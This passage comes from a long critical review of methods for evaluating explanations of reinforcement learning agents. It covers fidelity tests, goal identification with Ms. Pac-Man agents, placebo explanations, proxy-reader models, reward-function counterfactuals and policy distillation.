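| **Faithful** | Accurate information about the agent probably helped. The explanation is a good candidate for similar readers and tasks. | The display may be hard to read, or the information irrelevant to the task. A new design or more expert readers might change the result. |
| **Unfaithful** | People may have used the parts that were accurate or information from elsewhere, or the answer key may contain the same errors as the explanation. The result does not support trusting the explanation. | Nothing supports using the explanation. The study cannot show whether a faithful version would help. |

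The Pac-Man maps come closest to the unhelpful column, though their fidelity is uncertain. The xSRL graphs are harder to place because there was no control group. If they did help users, their low action fidelity for protected agents would put them nearer to "unfaithful but helpful".

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023), a study of counterfactual explanations, gives a clearer example of that outcome. A counterfactual shows how a game screen would have to change for the agent to choose a different action. The study introduced a program that generates such screens and compared it with an older one, whose screens changed the agent's decision less often. The older program still helped people, although Huber had expected it to mislead them. On average, participants identified the object that mattered most to an agent in 0.80 of three cases without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older program and 1.65 with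 the new one. Even an altered screen that fails to change the agent's action may give a useful hint, for example by changing the ghosts when they matter most to the agent.

People who saw the older program's explanations were nevertheless less satisfied (3.20 out of 5) than the control group, which saw none (3.77). Neither program helped people choose the right agent for a given task. An explanation can therefore improve scores without being faithful or persuasive, and it may not help with a different task.

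### When an unfaithful explanation persuades

The reverse case, in which people rate an unfaithful explanation highly, is more worrying. Those ratings show that the explanation is convincing, but not that anyone understands the agent better. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that explanations can encourage people to delegate to an agent without giving them evidence that they should. An assistant can also keep persuading people after giving them bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful assistant still persuaded people in 61% of final trials.

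Users can sometimes score well on a task even when the explanation is unfaithful. Suppose an unfaithful map highlights only the ball for one of the Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle. Viewers would probably like the map because it matches how they would play, and they would predict the agent's actions well until the opponent stood still. To detect this, a study has to include situations where the explanation and the agent's real reasons would lead to different actions.

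User studies would also benefit from a control group that sees false explanations, such as saliency maps from a network with random weights or from a different agent. If people rated these as highly as the real maps, their ratings would be weak evidence of fidelity.

### Testing the explanation that people see

A good fidelity score may not apply to the examples in a user study. If a method is faithful in 90% of states and researchers show people five states chosen at random, the chance that all five explanations are faithful is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Neither project chose its main examples at random. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV picked states with an unusually large gap between action-values, and Shefin and colleagues showed single-state values where estimated risk was highest. The highest estimates are also more likely to be too high, so average accuracy may be a poor measure of the accuracy of what participants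 saw.

The display can also differ from the tested explanation. In the Pac-Man videos, the agent made a new decision only every fourth frame. To reduce flicker, Huber and colleagues filled the frames in between with blends of successive saliency maps. The sanity check tested the original maps, but three of every four frames showed a blend.

In their study of decision trees, Qian and colleagues calculated fidelity for the full tree but based the participants' questions on a version cut down to three levels. The published questions don't seem to fit that version, because they list values for features 2, 4 and 12, whereas the tree's first test is on feature 13. It is therefore unclear which tree the participants read, and the fidelity score may be for a different one.

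Researchers could close these gaps by measuring fidelity on the exact examples and displays that participants see. They could then compare participants' answers when the explanation is right with their answers when it is wrong. For example, if people rely on a graph to predict an agent's actions, they should do worse when the graph predicts the wrong action. If they do equally well in both cases, their knowledge probably comes from somewhere else.

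Researchers can also test fidelity through prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. With a Pac-Man agent, a researcher could show people an explanation of one state, move a ghost, and ask what the agent will do now. Running the agent from the altered state would give the correct answer, regardless of what the study's designers believe. A wrong prediction could mean that the explanation was misleading or that the person misread it. To tell these apart, the researcher would also need to work out what the explanation implies for the altered state and compare that with what the agent does.

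## Asking people to identify an agent's goal in Ms. Pac-Man

Someone who can predict an agent's next move may still not know its goal. Gyevnar and Towers argued in January 2025 that researchers should test directly whether people understand the goal, because ratings cannot show that an explanation works. A rating is an opinion, which may depend on how the researcher words the question and who answers it.

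### Task measures for debugging and teamwork

Gyevnar and Towers propose task measures for two uses of explanations: finding faults in an agent and working alongside one.

| Use | What researchers measure | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Predicting the next action or actions | Easy to check in any environment | People can guess, and one action reveals little about a long plan |
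| Debugging | Choosing the agent's goal from a list | Easy to score | Researchers must train several agents on different rewards |
| Debugging | Predicting the next sub-goal | Informative when episodes are long | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Debugging | Saying what change to the state would change the action | Easy to check | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |
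| Teamwork | How well people and agents complete a task | Usually easy to score | A team can succeed without the explanation |
| Teamwork | How often teammates get in each other's way | A practical problem in real use | Hard to measure |
| Both | Time taken | Easy to record | Very noisy, and speed need not mean understanding |

The prediction tasks cover different spans of time. In one example, a soldier in a small grid world protects a villager from skeletons. The soldier's next action is to step north, its sub-goal is to cross the nearest bridge, and its goal is to keep the villager safe.

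### Four agents with different rewards

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) put goal prediction into practice in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward function.

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill, and +1 for each ghost eaten after a pill turns it blue |
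| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

Towers and colleagues included the goal of losing a life to see whether people can recognise behaviour that is irrational by human standards.

The correct answer is the reward the researchers used in training. It does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the agent, so it is more independent than the answer key in the tank study. Treating the reward as the agent's goal still assumes that each agent learned to pursue it well, but the researchers noticed that their agents sometimes made poor moves. One participant wrote of the videos, "Did it intend to get eaten or did it just make a mistake?"

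The study compared four kinds of explanation:

- *Videos of similar episodes.* A program finds a moment in the agent's training that resembles the current state and shows what the agent did next.
- *Reward forecasts.* Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, retrains the network to output the expected reward for each of the next 40 time steps separately. Participants saw these forecasts as a bar chart, with a summary by a language model.
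- *Next-action text.* A sentence names the agent's next action and gives no reason for it. Gyevnar and Towers had suggested that such a description could stand in for a group with no explanation.
- *SARFA maps.* A saliency map marks what influenced the choice of that action.

Towers and colleagues recruited 100 people online. Each person saw all four explanation methods in random order and answered four questions about each. For each question, they saw one game state with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. They also rated their confidence in every answer, and nobody told them whether they were right. The study used 20 states and four agents, which made 80 combinations for each method. Five people answered each combination, giving 400 answers per method.

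### Comparing the scores with guessing

With four options, guessing would give an average of 100 correct answers out of 400, or 25% accuracy. The standard deviation would be √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 8.7, so guessing would produce between 83 and 117 correct answers about 95% of the time.

| Explanation | Published accuracy | Correct answers out of 400 | Standard deviations from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
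| Videos of similar episodes | 53.0% | 213 | +13.0 |
| Reward forecasts | 34.9% | 140 | +4.6 |
| Next-action text | 28.7% | 115 | +1.7 |
| SARFA maps | 22.5% | 91 | −1.0 |

(The percentages calculated from the counts are at most a quarter of a percentage point higher than the published ones.) People scored above chance with the videos and the forecasts, but their scores with the text and the SARFA maps are consistent with guessing.

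This calculation treats the 400 answers as independent, but each person gave four of them. Someone who understands the videos will probably get several questions right, and someone who clicks through without reading will probably get several wrong, so four answers from one person provide less evidence than four from different people. In the most extreme case, where everyone gets either all four right or all four wrong, the study would provide only as much evidence as 100 independent answers, and the standard deviation would double to 17.3. The forecasts would still be 2.3 standard deviations above chance, and the videos 6.5.

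The actual dependence between each person's answers was much weaker. With the videos, 11 people got all four answers right and 9 got none, compared with about 8 and 5 expected if the answers had been independent. A harder problem is that all the answers concern the same 20 states. A few easy states could have raised a method's score, and another 20 states might have given different results.

### Why the forecasts worked for only one goal

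Towers and colleagues report that only one method beat chance, meaning that only the videos did so for every goal. With the forecasts, participants identified the agent trying to lose a life in 51 of 101 answers. For the other three agents combined, they were right in 89 of 299 answers, or 30%.

Losing a life is the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from bars below zero. The sign also helped them rule that goal out for the other agents, and they chose it in only 24 of the 299 answers about those agents. In the remaining 275, they picked one of the three goals with positive rewards and were right 32% of the time, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing. Participants therefore seem to have learned nothing from the forecasts beyond the sign of the rewards.

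The forecasts also differed in how often they predicted a reward, which was every two or three steps for the dot-eating agent, every 20 to 30 for the pill-and-ghost agent, and every step for the surviving agent. Towers suspects that participants lacked the technical knowledge to use this spacing. That is plausible, although people with experience of AI did no better over the whole survey than people without it (33.0% against 36.2%).

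Scores for single goals can also mislead if people favour one answer. With the next-action text, participants correctly identified the surviving agent in 46 of 100 answers. However, they answered "survive" in 144 of all 400, so they would have been right about 36 times even if the text had told them nothing. With the videos, they correctly identified the pill-and-ghost agent in 69 of 100 answers, but they also chose the pill-and-ghost goal slightly more often than the correct one when shown the dot-eating agent.

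For the SARFA maps, Towers and colleagues emphasise that the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. They infer that people consistently misread the maps because people and networks disagree about which features matter. The evidence for this is weak. If everyone had guessed at random, the most popular answer would still have been wrong for all four agents about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). A chi-squared test on the published counts also shows no reliable link between an agent's goal and the answers people gave (p ≈ 0.2). A simpler explanation is that the maps gave participants no information about the goal.

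### Confidence, ease and understanding

Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those were right. The table shows accuracy at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets. The last two columns give participants' average ratings of each method, out of 5.

| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Ease | Understanding |
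|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecasts | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-action text | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA maps | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Accuracy rose steadily with confidence only for the videos. People said they understood the next-action text almost as well as the videos, although their accuracy with the text was close to chance. They rated the forecasts lowest, even though they were more accurate with them than with the text or the maps. Ratings alone would have correctly ranked the videos first but put the forecasts, the second-best method, last.

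People with higher average confidence were only slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.159). Accuracy correlated more strongly with the time people took over their answers (0.325). Some participants may have hurried, and the survey had no attention checks after its comprehension questions.

Towers and colleagues conclude that self-report questions cannot establish whether an explanation is effective. Their results support this, but are weaker evidence that ratings never correlate with understanding. With the text and the SARFA maps, participants were guessing, so their accuracy depended on luck and was almost certain not to correlate with their ratings. The scores were also noisy because each method had only four questions. The more worrying result is that people often did not realise they were guessing.

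Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found a similar pattern with a simulated classifier instead of an agent. They asked 200 people to predict how the classifier would label line charts, each with a highlighted region that supposedly showed what the label was based on. The researchers controlled how much of the highlighting overlapped with the region that determined the label. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

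| Overlap with the true region | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

When the highlighting was fully correct, people's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. At lower fidelity levels, most correlations were close to zero. Guessing explains part of this, but some people in the 85% group still scored highly, and their ratings mostly did not distinguish them from the others. In the 55% group, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw correct highlighting. Users who cannot check an explanation's fidelity therefore have little way of knowing whether their confidence is justified.

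### Placebo explanations

If people are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them, an empty one might satisfy them as much as a good one. Shymanski and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles. During practice, an assistant recommended moves to three groups. One group received no explanations. Another received placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but give no information, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third received actionable explanations, which contain something a player could use again, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

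Everyone then solved test puzzles without help. The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so a player who needed two moves and 30 seconds scored 0.129. The average score was 0.129 after actionable explanations, 0.110 after none and 0.102 after placebos. Only the difference between actionable and placebo explanations was significant (p = 0.024).

Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. This fits the idea that people find empty and useful explanations equally satisfying, but it does not support the researchers' other prediction, that any coherent explanation would satisfy people more than none. The test scores also warrant caution, because Shymanski and colleagues kept only 208 of the 371 test attempts, mainly by removing unfinished puzzles, which discards many of the failures. The 208 attempts are also not independent, because they came from only 70 people.

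In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger experiment that avoids most of these problems. They asked 189 people to choose the age at which hypothetical Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Placebo explanations repeated that the best age depends on factors such as lifespan. Actionable explanations gave a rule, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

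| Explanation in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| Actionable | 2.52 years |
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebo | 3.05 years |

Actionable explanations did significantly better than placebos on this measure (p = 0.0025), but not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.073). People given actionable explanations did earn significantly larger bonuses for accurate answers than people given no explanation (p = 0.036). The placebo and actionable groups were equally satisfied with the assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

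Some ratings did correlate with performance. People who were more satisfied with the practice session made smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.39), and so did people who thought the explanations had helped them (−0.32). However, participants gave these ratings after seeing their error on every test answer, so the ratings may reflect how well they thought they had done. The Ms. Pac-Man participants had no such feedback.

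Researchers wrote the explanations by hand in both experiments, so the results concern how people respond to explanations and don't measure how well any method explains a trained agent.

### SARFA's good fidelity and poor goal identification

Participants who saw SARFA's maps identified the Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal no better than chance. Yet in the benchmark by Huber and colleagues, SARFA was the best method in three of four games at finding pixels that affect the advantage of the chosen action, at least with black filler. These results are compatible because the benchmark did not test whether people could infer an agent's goal from the maps.

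The two studies used different agents. Huber's Pac-Man agent learned from the game score, while Towers and colleagues used four agents with custom rewards and a different type of vision network. A method can be faithful for one agent but not another, and nobody has published SARFA's fidelity for these four agents.

The studies also tested different things. The benchmark measured how the highlighted pixels affect the agent's output, while the participants had to infer from those pixels which reward the agent had learned from. An action's advantage reflects future rewards, but it concerns one choice in one state, whereas a goal becomes apparent over many choices.

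Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction and a ghost is approaching from the left. The agent whose goal is to survive goes right to avoid the ghost, and the agent whose goal is to lose a life goes left to meet it. A faithful map could highlight the ghost in both cases, because removing the ghost would change both decisions. Both maps would deserve a good fidelity score without revealing the agent's goal. One participant had this difficulty and could not tell whether the heat maps marked "places to escape to" or objects of interest. Another thought they showed an average of the agent's movements, which is not what SARFA calculates.

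Running Huber's insertion metric on the four agents would help to show whether the maps themselves were at fault.

### Is goal identification fair to methods that explain one action?

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA to explain a single move, and their human study was closer to that purpose. They gave 40 skilled players 15 chess puzzles, with or without saliency maps for the move that the chess program Stockfish would play.

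| Map shown | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| SARFA | 72.4% |
| None | 56.7% |
| Blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% |
| Method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% |

Puri and colleagues describe the last of these methods as marginally better than no map, but their figures contradict this. The task suits SARFA because each puzzle has one correct move. It may suit SARFA too well, since a map of the pieces involved in Stockfish's move is also a hint about the solution.

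Identifying goals is much harder for such methods. According to Towers, agents with different goals shared the same best action in nine of the 20 Ms. Pac-Man states. The next-action text was identical for those agents, so nobody could have used it to tell them apart. This explains only a small part of the low score, though. If exactly two agents shared an action in each of the nine states, someone who knew how every agent would act could still get 89% of the answers right. The participants, who got 28.7% right, had to imagine what each agent would do.

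The comparison also favours the videos, because they show a stretch of play while a map or a sentence covers one moment. Their lead may therefore come more from how much behaviour people saw than from how the clips were chosen. Towers and colleagues could have separated these effects by including ordinary clips of each agent. They could also have made the comparison fairer to SARFA's maps by laying them over the same clips.

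This study therefore doesn't show that SARFA fails to explain single actions, but it is a reasonable test of inferring an agent's goals from saliency maps, as researchers did in many of the claims that Atrey and colleagues collected. The Ms. Pac-Man participants tried something similar, using single maps and a question with a known answer, and did no better than guessing.

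## Replacing the human reader with a learned model

Towers and colleagues needed 100 participants to compare four explanation methods on four agents. A developer with dozens of variants to compare cannot run a study like that for each one. Some researchers therefore use a proxy reader, a model that stands in for the human reader. They train it on the explanations and test whether it can predict what the agent does, or what its reward function outputs, in new cases.

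### Training a model to answer the participants' questions

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) generalized this idea in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They train a separate model for each kind of explanation to answer the questions that participants in a user study would answer, giving it the same information a participant would see. If one model answers new questions more accurately than another, the explanations it received contain more usable information for that task. A model that receives no explanations serves as the control.

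They compared these models with people on three tasks, all about classifiers rather than agents. In one, both had to predict whether a classifier's output would rise if a particular feature of the input increased. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and GAM, which all score how much each feature matters.

| Explanation | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
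| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME came out far ahead for both the people and the model. The model was much more accurate than the people, even with similar practice. It trained on 1,000 examples for this table, but it had already reached 94.5% with 16, about as many as the people practised on. The other three rows are in the opposite order for people, but those differences are too small to mean much. Chen and colleagues advise using only large gaps to choose which explanations to test on people.

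### Explaining a learned reward function with pairs

In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) tested explanations of a reward function using a learned model in place of a human reader. Designers often cannot write down a reward function that captures what they want, so they have a program infer one from examples of good behaviour. The inferred function may be wrong, and because it is a neural network, nobody can check it by reading it.

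Their test environment is a small grid representing a burning building, with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. The true reward was 10 points for each rescue and 1 point for each step spent using the extinguisher. They trained an expert agent on this reward, recorded 1,000 of its runs, and used a learning algorithm to infer a reward function from the recordings. The explanations describe the inferred function.

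Each explanation pairs two short stretches of behaviour that begin in the same state. One shows what an agent trained on the inferred reward function did, and the other, the counterfactual, shows what would have happened if it had acted differently. Each comes with its average reward per step. In a driving example, a car that goes straight receives 4 and a car that swerves receives 2. A reader might guess that the function penalises swerving, or that it penalises getting close to the other lane, and would need more pairs to tell which.

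A program chooses the pairs using six criteria from earlier work on counterfactual explanations. The original stretch is t, the counterfactual is t′, and R(t) is the average reward of stretch t.

- *Validity* is the size of the difference in reward, |R(t) − R(t′)|. A large difference gives the reader something to explain.
- *Proximity* measures how similar the two stretches are. The program matches each step with the closest step in the other stretch, and compares the player's position, the action taken and the positions of the people still in danger.
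- *Diversity* favours pairs that differ from earlier ones in length, in starting time, and in whether the counterfactual earns more or less than the original.
- *State importance* favours starting points where the agent strongly prefers some actions to others. It has the same purpose as the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS but uses action probabilities: Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over all actions a.
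- *Realisticness* is R(t′) − R(t). An agent trained on the reward function would be more likely to produce a counterfactual that earns a high reward.
- *Sparsity* favours short pairs, by minimising the combined length of t and t′. Elsewhere the word usually means changing few features.

The program rescales each criterion from 0 to 1 and adds them with adjustable weights. The criteria conflict, since a large difference in reward is easier to find between stretches that are long or dissimilar. Wehner and colleagues compared two ways of searching for good pairs, using randomly generated pairs as a baseline. One is a tree search that explores many possible sequences of actions. The other departs from the original for three steps and then lets the agent continue as usual.

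### A neural network as the reader

The proxy reader was a four-layer neural network. It did not see the grid, but received 46 hand-made features of each stretch, such as the number of people rescued, the steps spent on the extinguisher and the average distance to the nearest person. It trained on 800 pairs with two losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce. If M(t) is the network's prediction for a stretch, the losses for one pair are:

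single loss = (M(t) − R(t))² + (M(t′) − R(t′))²

contrastive loss = [(M(t) − M(t′)) − (R(t) − R(t′))]²

The true rewards in the driving pair are 4 and 2. A network that predicts 5 and 3 has a single loss of 2 but a contrastive loss of 0, because it gets the difference right. A network that predicts 4 and 3 has a single loss of 1 and a contrastive loss of 1. Wehner and colleagues included the contrastive loss because people learn from counterfactuals by comparing the two cases. The two tasks share most of the network, but each has its own final layer.

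The score is the Pearson correlation between the network's predictions and the reward function's outputs on pairs not used in training. It does not change if a constant is added to every prediction or if every prediction is multiplied by the same positive number. This suits reward functions because such changes generally leave the best behaviour the same. Wehner (2023) gives the exact figures in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, the thesis on which the paper is based.

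| Source of the training pairs | Predicting single rewards | Predicting differences |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Departing for three steps | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Random | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Even the best correlation, 0.60, accounts for only 36% of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest this could be due to too few examples, information lost in the 46 features, a noisy reward function, or pairs that cover too few situations.

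Another result in the thesis helps to choose between these explanations. The test set for the table mixed pairs from all three sources. Wehner also tested the networks on new pairs from the same source as their training pairs, and reports correlations of at least 0.95 for all three sources. The features therefore contain nearly everything needed to predict each kind of pair, and noise cannot be the main problem either. The most likely explanation is that each source covers a narrow range of situations, and what a network learned from one did not carry over to the others.

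This also makes the ranking less clear. When Wehner and colleagues compared the three sources, both search methods chose short stretches that began around step 21 of 75 on average, while random pairs were longer and began around step 43. Two-thirds of the mixed test set therefore came from methods that select similar stretches, which probably put the network trained on random pairs at a disadvantage. The search methods also used whichever of 30 sets of weights had given this kind of network its best scores, while random pairs have no weights to tune.

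The 800 pairs contain 1,600 stretches labelled with their rewards, and a network could learn from those labels without any counterfactuals. The researchers could have made a more basic comparison by training another network on 1,600 unpaired stretches to find out whether the pairing helps. Wehner proposes a similar comparison for a future user study, in which one group would see pairs and another would see twice as many single stretches.

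### What the network's preferences reveal about people

Wehner and colleagues also used the network to test which criteria make pairs informative. They generated pairs with 30 random sets of weights on the criteria and checked whether a higher weight on a criterion went with a better score. Validity was most strongly related to the score. Realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance were moderately related to it, while sparsity barely helped and may have done slight harm on the contrastive task.

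People may still need short explanations. Wehner and colleagues point out that a network can process many features at once, whereas people can draw inferences about only a few. The experiment was also a weak test of length, because the stretches from the tree search were already under three steps long on average. The best-scoring set of weights for the contrastive task gave sparsity a high weight (0.85 out of 1), though with only 30 sets this could be due to chance.

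The results also depended on the type of model. When Wehner and colleagues replaced the network with a linear regression, departing for three steps beat the tree search, and correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4. They regard this as fairly weak evidence against the tree search because the linear model did so badly. But if changing the statistical model can change which method does best, there is little reason to assume that the same method would do best with people.

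The paper states that its experiments do not prove the explanations inform humans. Wehner adds in the thesis that nobody could show a person 800 examples, and hopes that people would need fewer. The only human evidence is anecdotal. The researchers and a few informal testers looked at pairs and noticed that the inferred function sometimes assigned no value to using the extinguisher, and that it often gave higher rewards for standing on a person's square, even when this brought no apparent benefit.

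The explanations are meant to expose flaws like these, but the correlation cannot show whether a reader would spot them. A network that predicts a flawed reward function perfectly has reproduced the flaw, but it has no information about what the designers wanted. To find the mistake, a person needs to know both what the function rewards and what the designers wanted it to reward.

Fidelity is less of a concern for the pairs, because the rewards they display are the function's actual outputs. Explanations in words need a separate check. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which explains the reward models used to train language models, tests whether its explanations predict which of two responses a reward model prefers. It also edits a response to add or remove the feature named in the explanation, and checks whether the reward changes in the expected direction.

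### Two ways to generalise from examples

Wehner's network was not meant to imitate how people think. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) paid more attention to this in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. They studied summaries that show an agent's actions in a few states, and considered two models of how a reader might work out from them what the agent would do in other states.

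The goal-inferring model assumes that the agent's reward is a weighted sum of features of the state. It searches for weights that would explain the actions in the summary, then plans as an agent with those goals would. In a new state, the copying model predicts the actions that the summary shows in the most similar states, without inferring a goal.

Suppose a summary shows an agent on a grid of coloured tiles moving right onto a blue tile. The goal-inferring model may assign a high value to blue tiles and predict that an agent standing above one will move down. The copying model would need an example with similar surroundings to predict this, and without one it might predict another move to the right.

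Each model needs a different summary. For the goal-inferring model, a program picks short sequences of moves that rule out as many wrong reward functions as possible. For the copying model, it adds one state at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the model's errors on the remaining states.

Lage and colleagues tested summaries made for one model on the other, then gave the same summaries to 147 people recruited online. One task used the coloured grid. In the other, an agent treated simulated HIV patients by deciding which of two drugs to give, based on six measurements shown as bar charts with disguised names. Each person saw one summary for one task, predicted nine actions, and described how they made their predictions. Guessing would give 25% accuracy in the HIV task and 20% in the grid.

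| Task | Summary made for | Copying model | Goal-inferring model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Copying | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV | Goal inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | Copying | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | Goal inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

The drop in accuracy from a mismatch appears enormous for the two models, but Lage and colleagues deliberately chose summaries and questions that showed the effect. Across all the states left out of the summaries, the copying model still got 76% right in the HIV task with the wrong summary, compared with 89% with its own. The other three mismatches still caused large drops in accuracy.

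### People who fit neither model

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described some form of copying, such as choosing "based on the similarity of the blood tests levels", and only one described inferring a goal. People also did significantly better with the summary made for copying, as the theory predicts, although the gap was 12 percentage points for people and 34 for the copying model. The format may have contributed, because one summary showed separate states and the other showed sequences.

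In the grid, by contrast, 27% of people described inferring a goal (one thought the agent was "always working towards a blue square") and 15% described copying. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. Those who inferred a goal got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who copied. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may be more inclined to copy when a subject is unfamiliar, as HIV treatment was.

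In the grid, people did about equally well with either summary, even those who inferred goals and so supposedly reasoned like the goal-inferring model. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 22% with the wrong summary. Only 20 people inferred goals, so the study could have missed a modest difference among them, but hardly one that large. A developer who relied on the model would have rejected a summary that worked about as well for people as the other one.

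A mismatch may not have hurt people's performance because they noticed features that neither model used. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colour of the tiles mattered to it. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shape of the bar charts.

Because strategies vary between people as well as between tasks, Lage and colleagues recommend involving the user when choosing a summary. Later work on teaching people about robots tries to track what a person believes as they learn. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) models which alternative behaviours a person is likely to consider, given what they currently believe about the robot's reward. Its estimates of test question difficulty correlated well with people's performance and confidence. *Closed-loop Teaching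 via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) keeps a large set of possible beliefs and reweights them after each demonstration or test answer, then chooses the next demonstration to fill a gap in the person's understanding. This method needs test answers from real people, so it saves less effort than Wehner's network, but those answers can correct a wrong assumption about the reader.

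### Scoring explanations by formula

It takes even less work to skip the reader and score each explanation with formulas like Wehner's criteria. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) checked seven such metrics against human ratings. Their 85 explanations concerned classifiers for mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, not agents, and showed which details of a case would have to change for the classifier to put it in another category. The metrics included the number of details changed, the total size of the changes and the distance from real cases.

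In the study, 167 participants rated explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Across all 85 explanations, only one of the seven metrics correlated significantly with the average of these ratings, at 0.307. That metric measures how much closer the altered case is to real examples of its new category than to examples of any other. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value.

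Results varied between datasets. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings, with coefficients from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom explanations. However, their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. If they used the raw ratings, the correlations mean the opposite, though they still differ between datasets.

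Adding metrics did not reliably improve the predictions. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of predictive model, and on average each kind did worse than predicting the mean rating every time. One example they examine closely is satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, where the best combination used three metrics and explained 33% of the variation. Using more than four made the predictions worse.

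With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Its results are good evidence that none of these metrics can replace ratings, but a weaker correlation between the metrics and the ratings could easily exist. The ratings are also self-reported, so a metric that fails to predict them might still predict how well people perform a task.

Metrics based on people's actual choices may do better. In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the explanations favoured by proximity in 63.81% of cases. The researchers then studied how 41 people judged explanations of credit decisions, and used the findings to build a model that predicted users' preferences with 84.37% accuracy.

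### Choosing what to test on people

A high score from a proxy reader shows that the explanations contain information about the agent or reward function, and that a learner of that type can extract it from the number of examples it was given. A person might still fail to extract it, because people have less time and see fewer examples. People may also use a strategy that the model lacks.

A model that matches people's average results may still use explanations differently from them. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations with Simulated User Studies* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared trained models with professional fraud analysts. Three kinds of explanation had failed to improve the analysts' decisions, and the models showed no significant benefit either. But on individual transactions, the models' outputs predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the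 original fraud score did. Martin and colleagues still recommend using such models to select explanations before a user study, but not to replace the study.

A low score also does not prove that people cannot learn from an explanation, even if the model is powerful. In Lage's grid, people given either summary did better than the mismatched model, which got only 11% or 22% right, because they brought knowledge and habits that the model did not have.

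A language model and a model trained on the explanations can give different results when used in place of a human reader. The language model may seem the more natural substitute because it also brings background knowledge. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared the two approaches on explanations of language models. For one type of explanation, lists of influential features turned into sentences with a template, the improvements measured by a language model judge had a weak or negative correlation with those measured by a trained model.

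## Judging the readability of policies written as trees and programs

Some researchers calculate how readable an explanation is from its size or running time, without using human readers. They can do this when the explanation is itself a policy, such as a decision tree or a short program, because a computer can run it. There has long been little evidence of how well people understand such policies. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) pointed out that earlier work claimed tree policies were easier to understand than neural networks without testing this on people.

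### Distilling a network into a simpler policy

Researchers usually obtain a readable policy by training a neural network first and then teaching a simpler policy to imitate it, which they call distillation. The network is the expert and the simpler policy is the student. The most basic method, behaviour cloning, records the expert's actions and fits the student to them. Because a student can drift into states the expert never visited, a method called DAgger also collects examples from the student's own attempts:

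1. The expert plays, and a program records each state and the expert's action in it.
2. The program fits a student, such as a decision tree, to these examples.
3. The student plays and makes its own mistakes.
4. The expert labels every state the student reached with the action it would have taken there.
5. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones, fits a new student and returns to step 3.

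If a student lander drifts far to the left, for example, the next student learns from the expert how to recover. A variant called Q-DAgger also weights each state by V(s) − min Q(s, a), which measures how much the worst action in that state would reduce the expected return.

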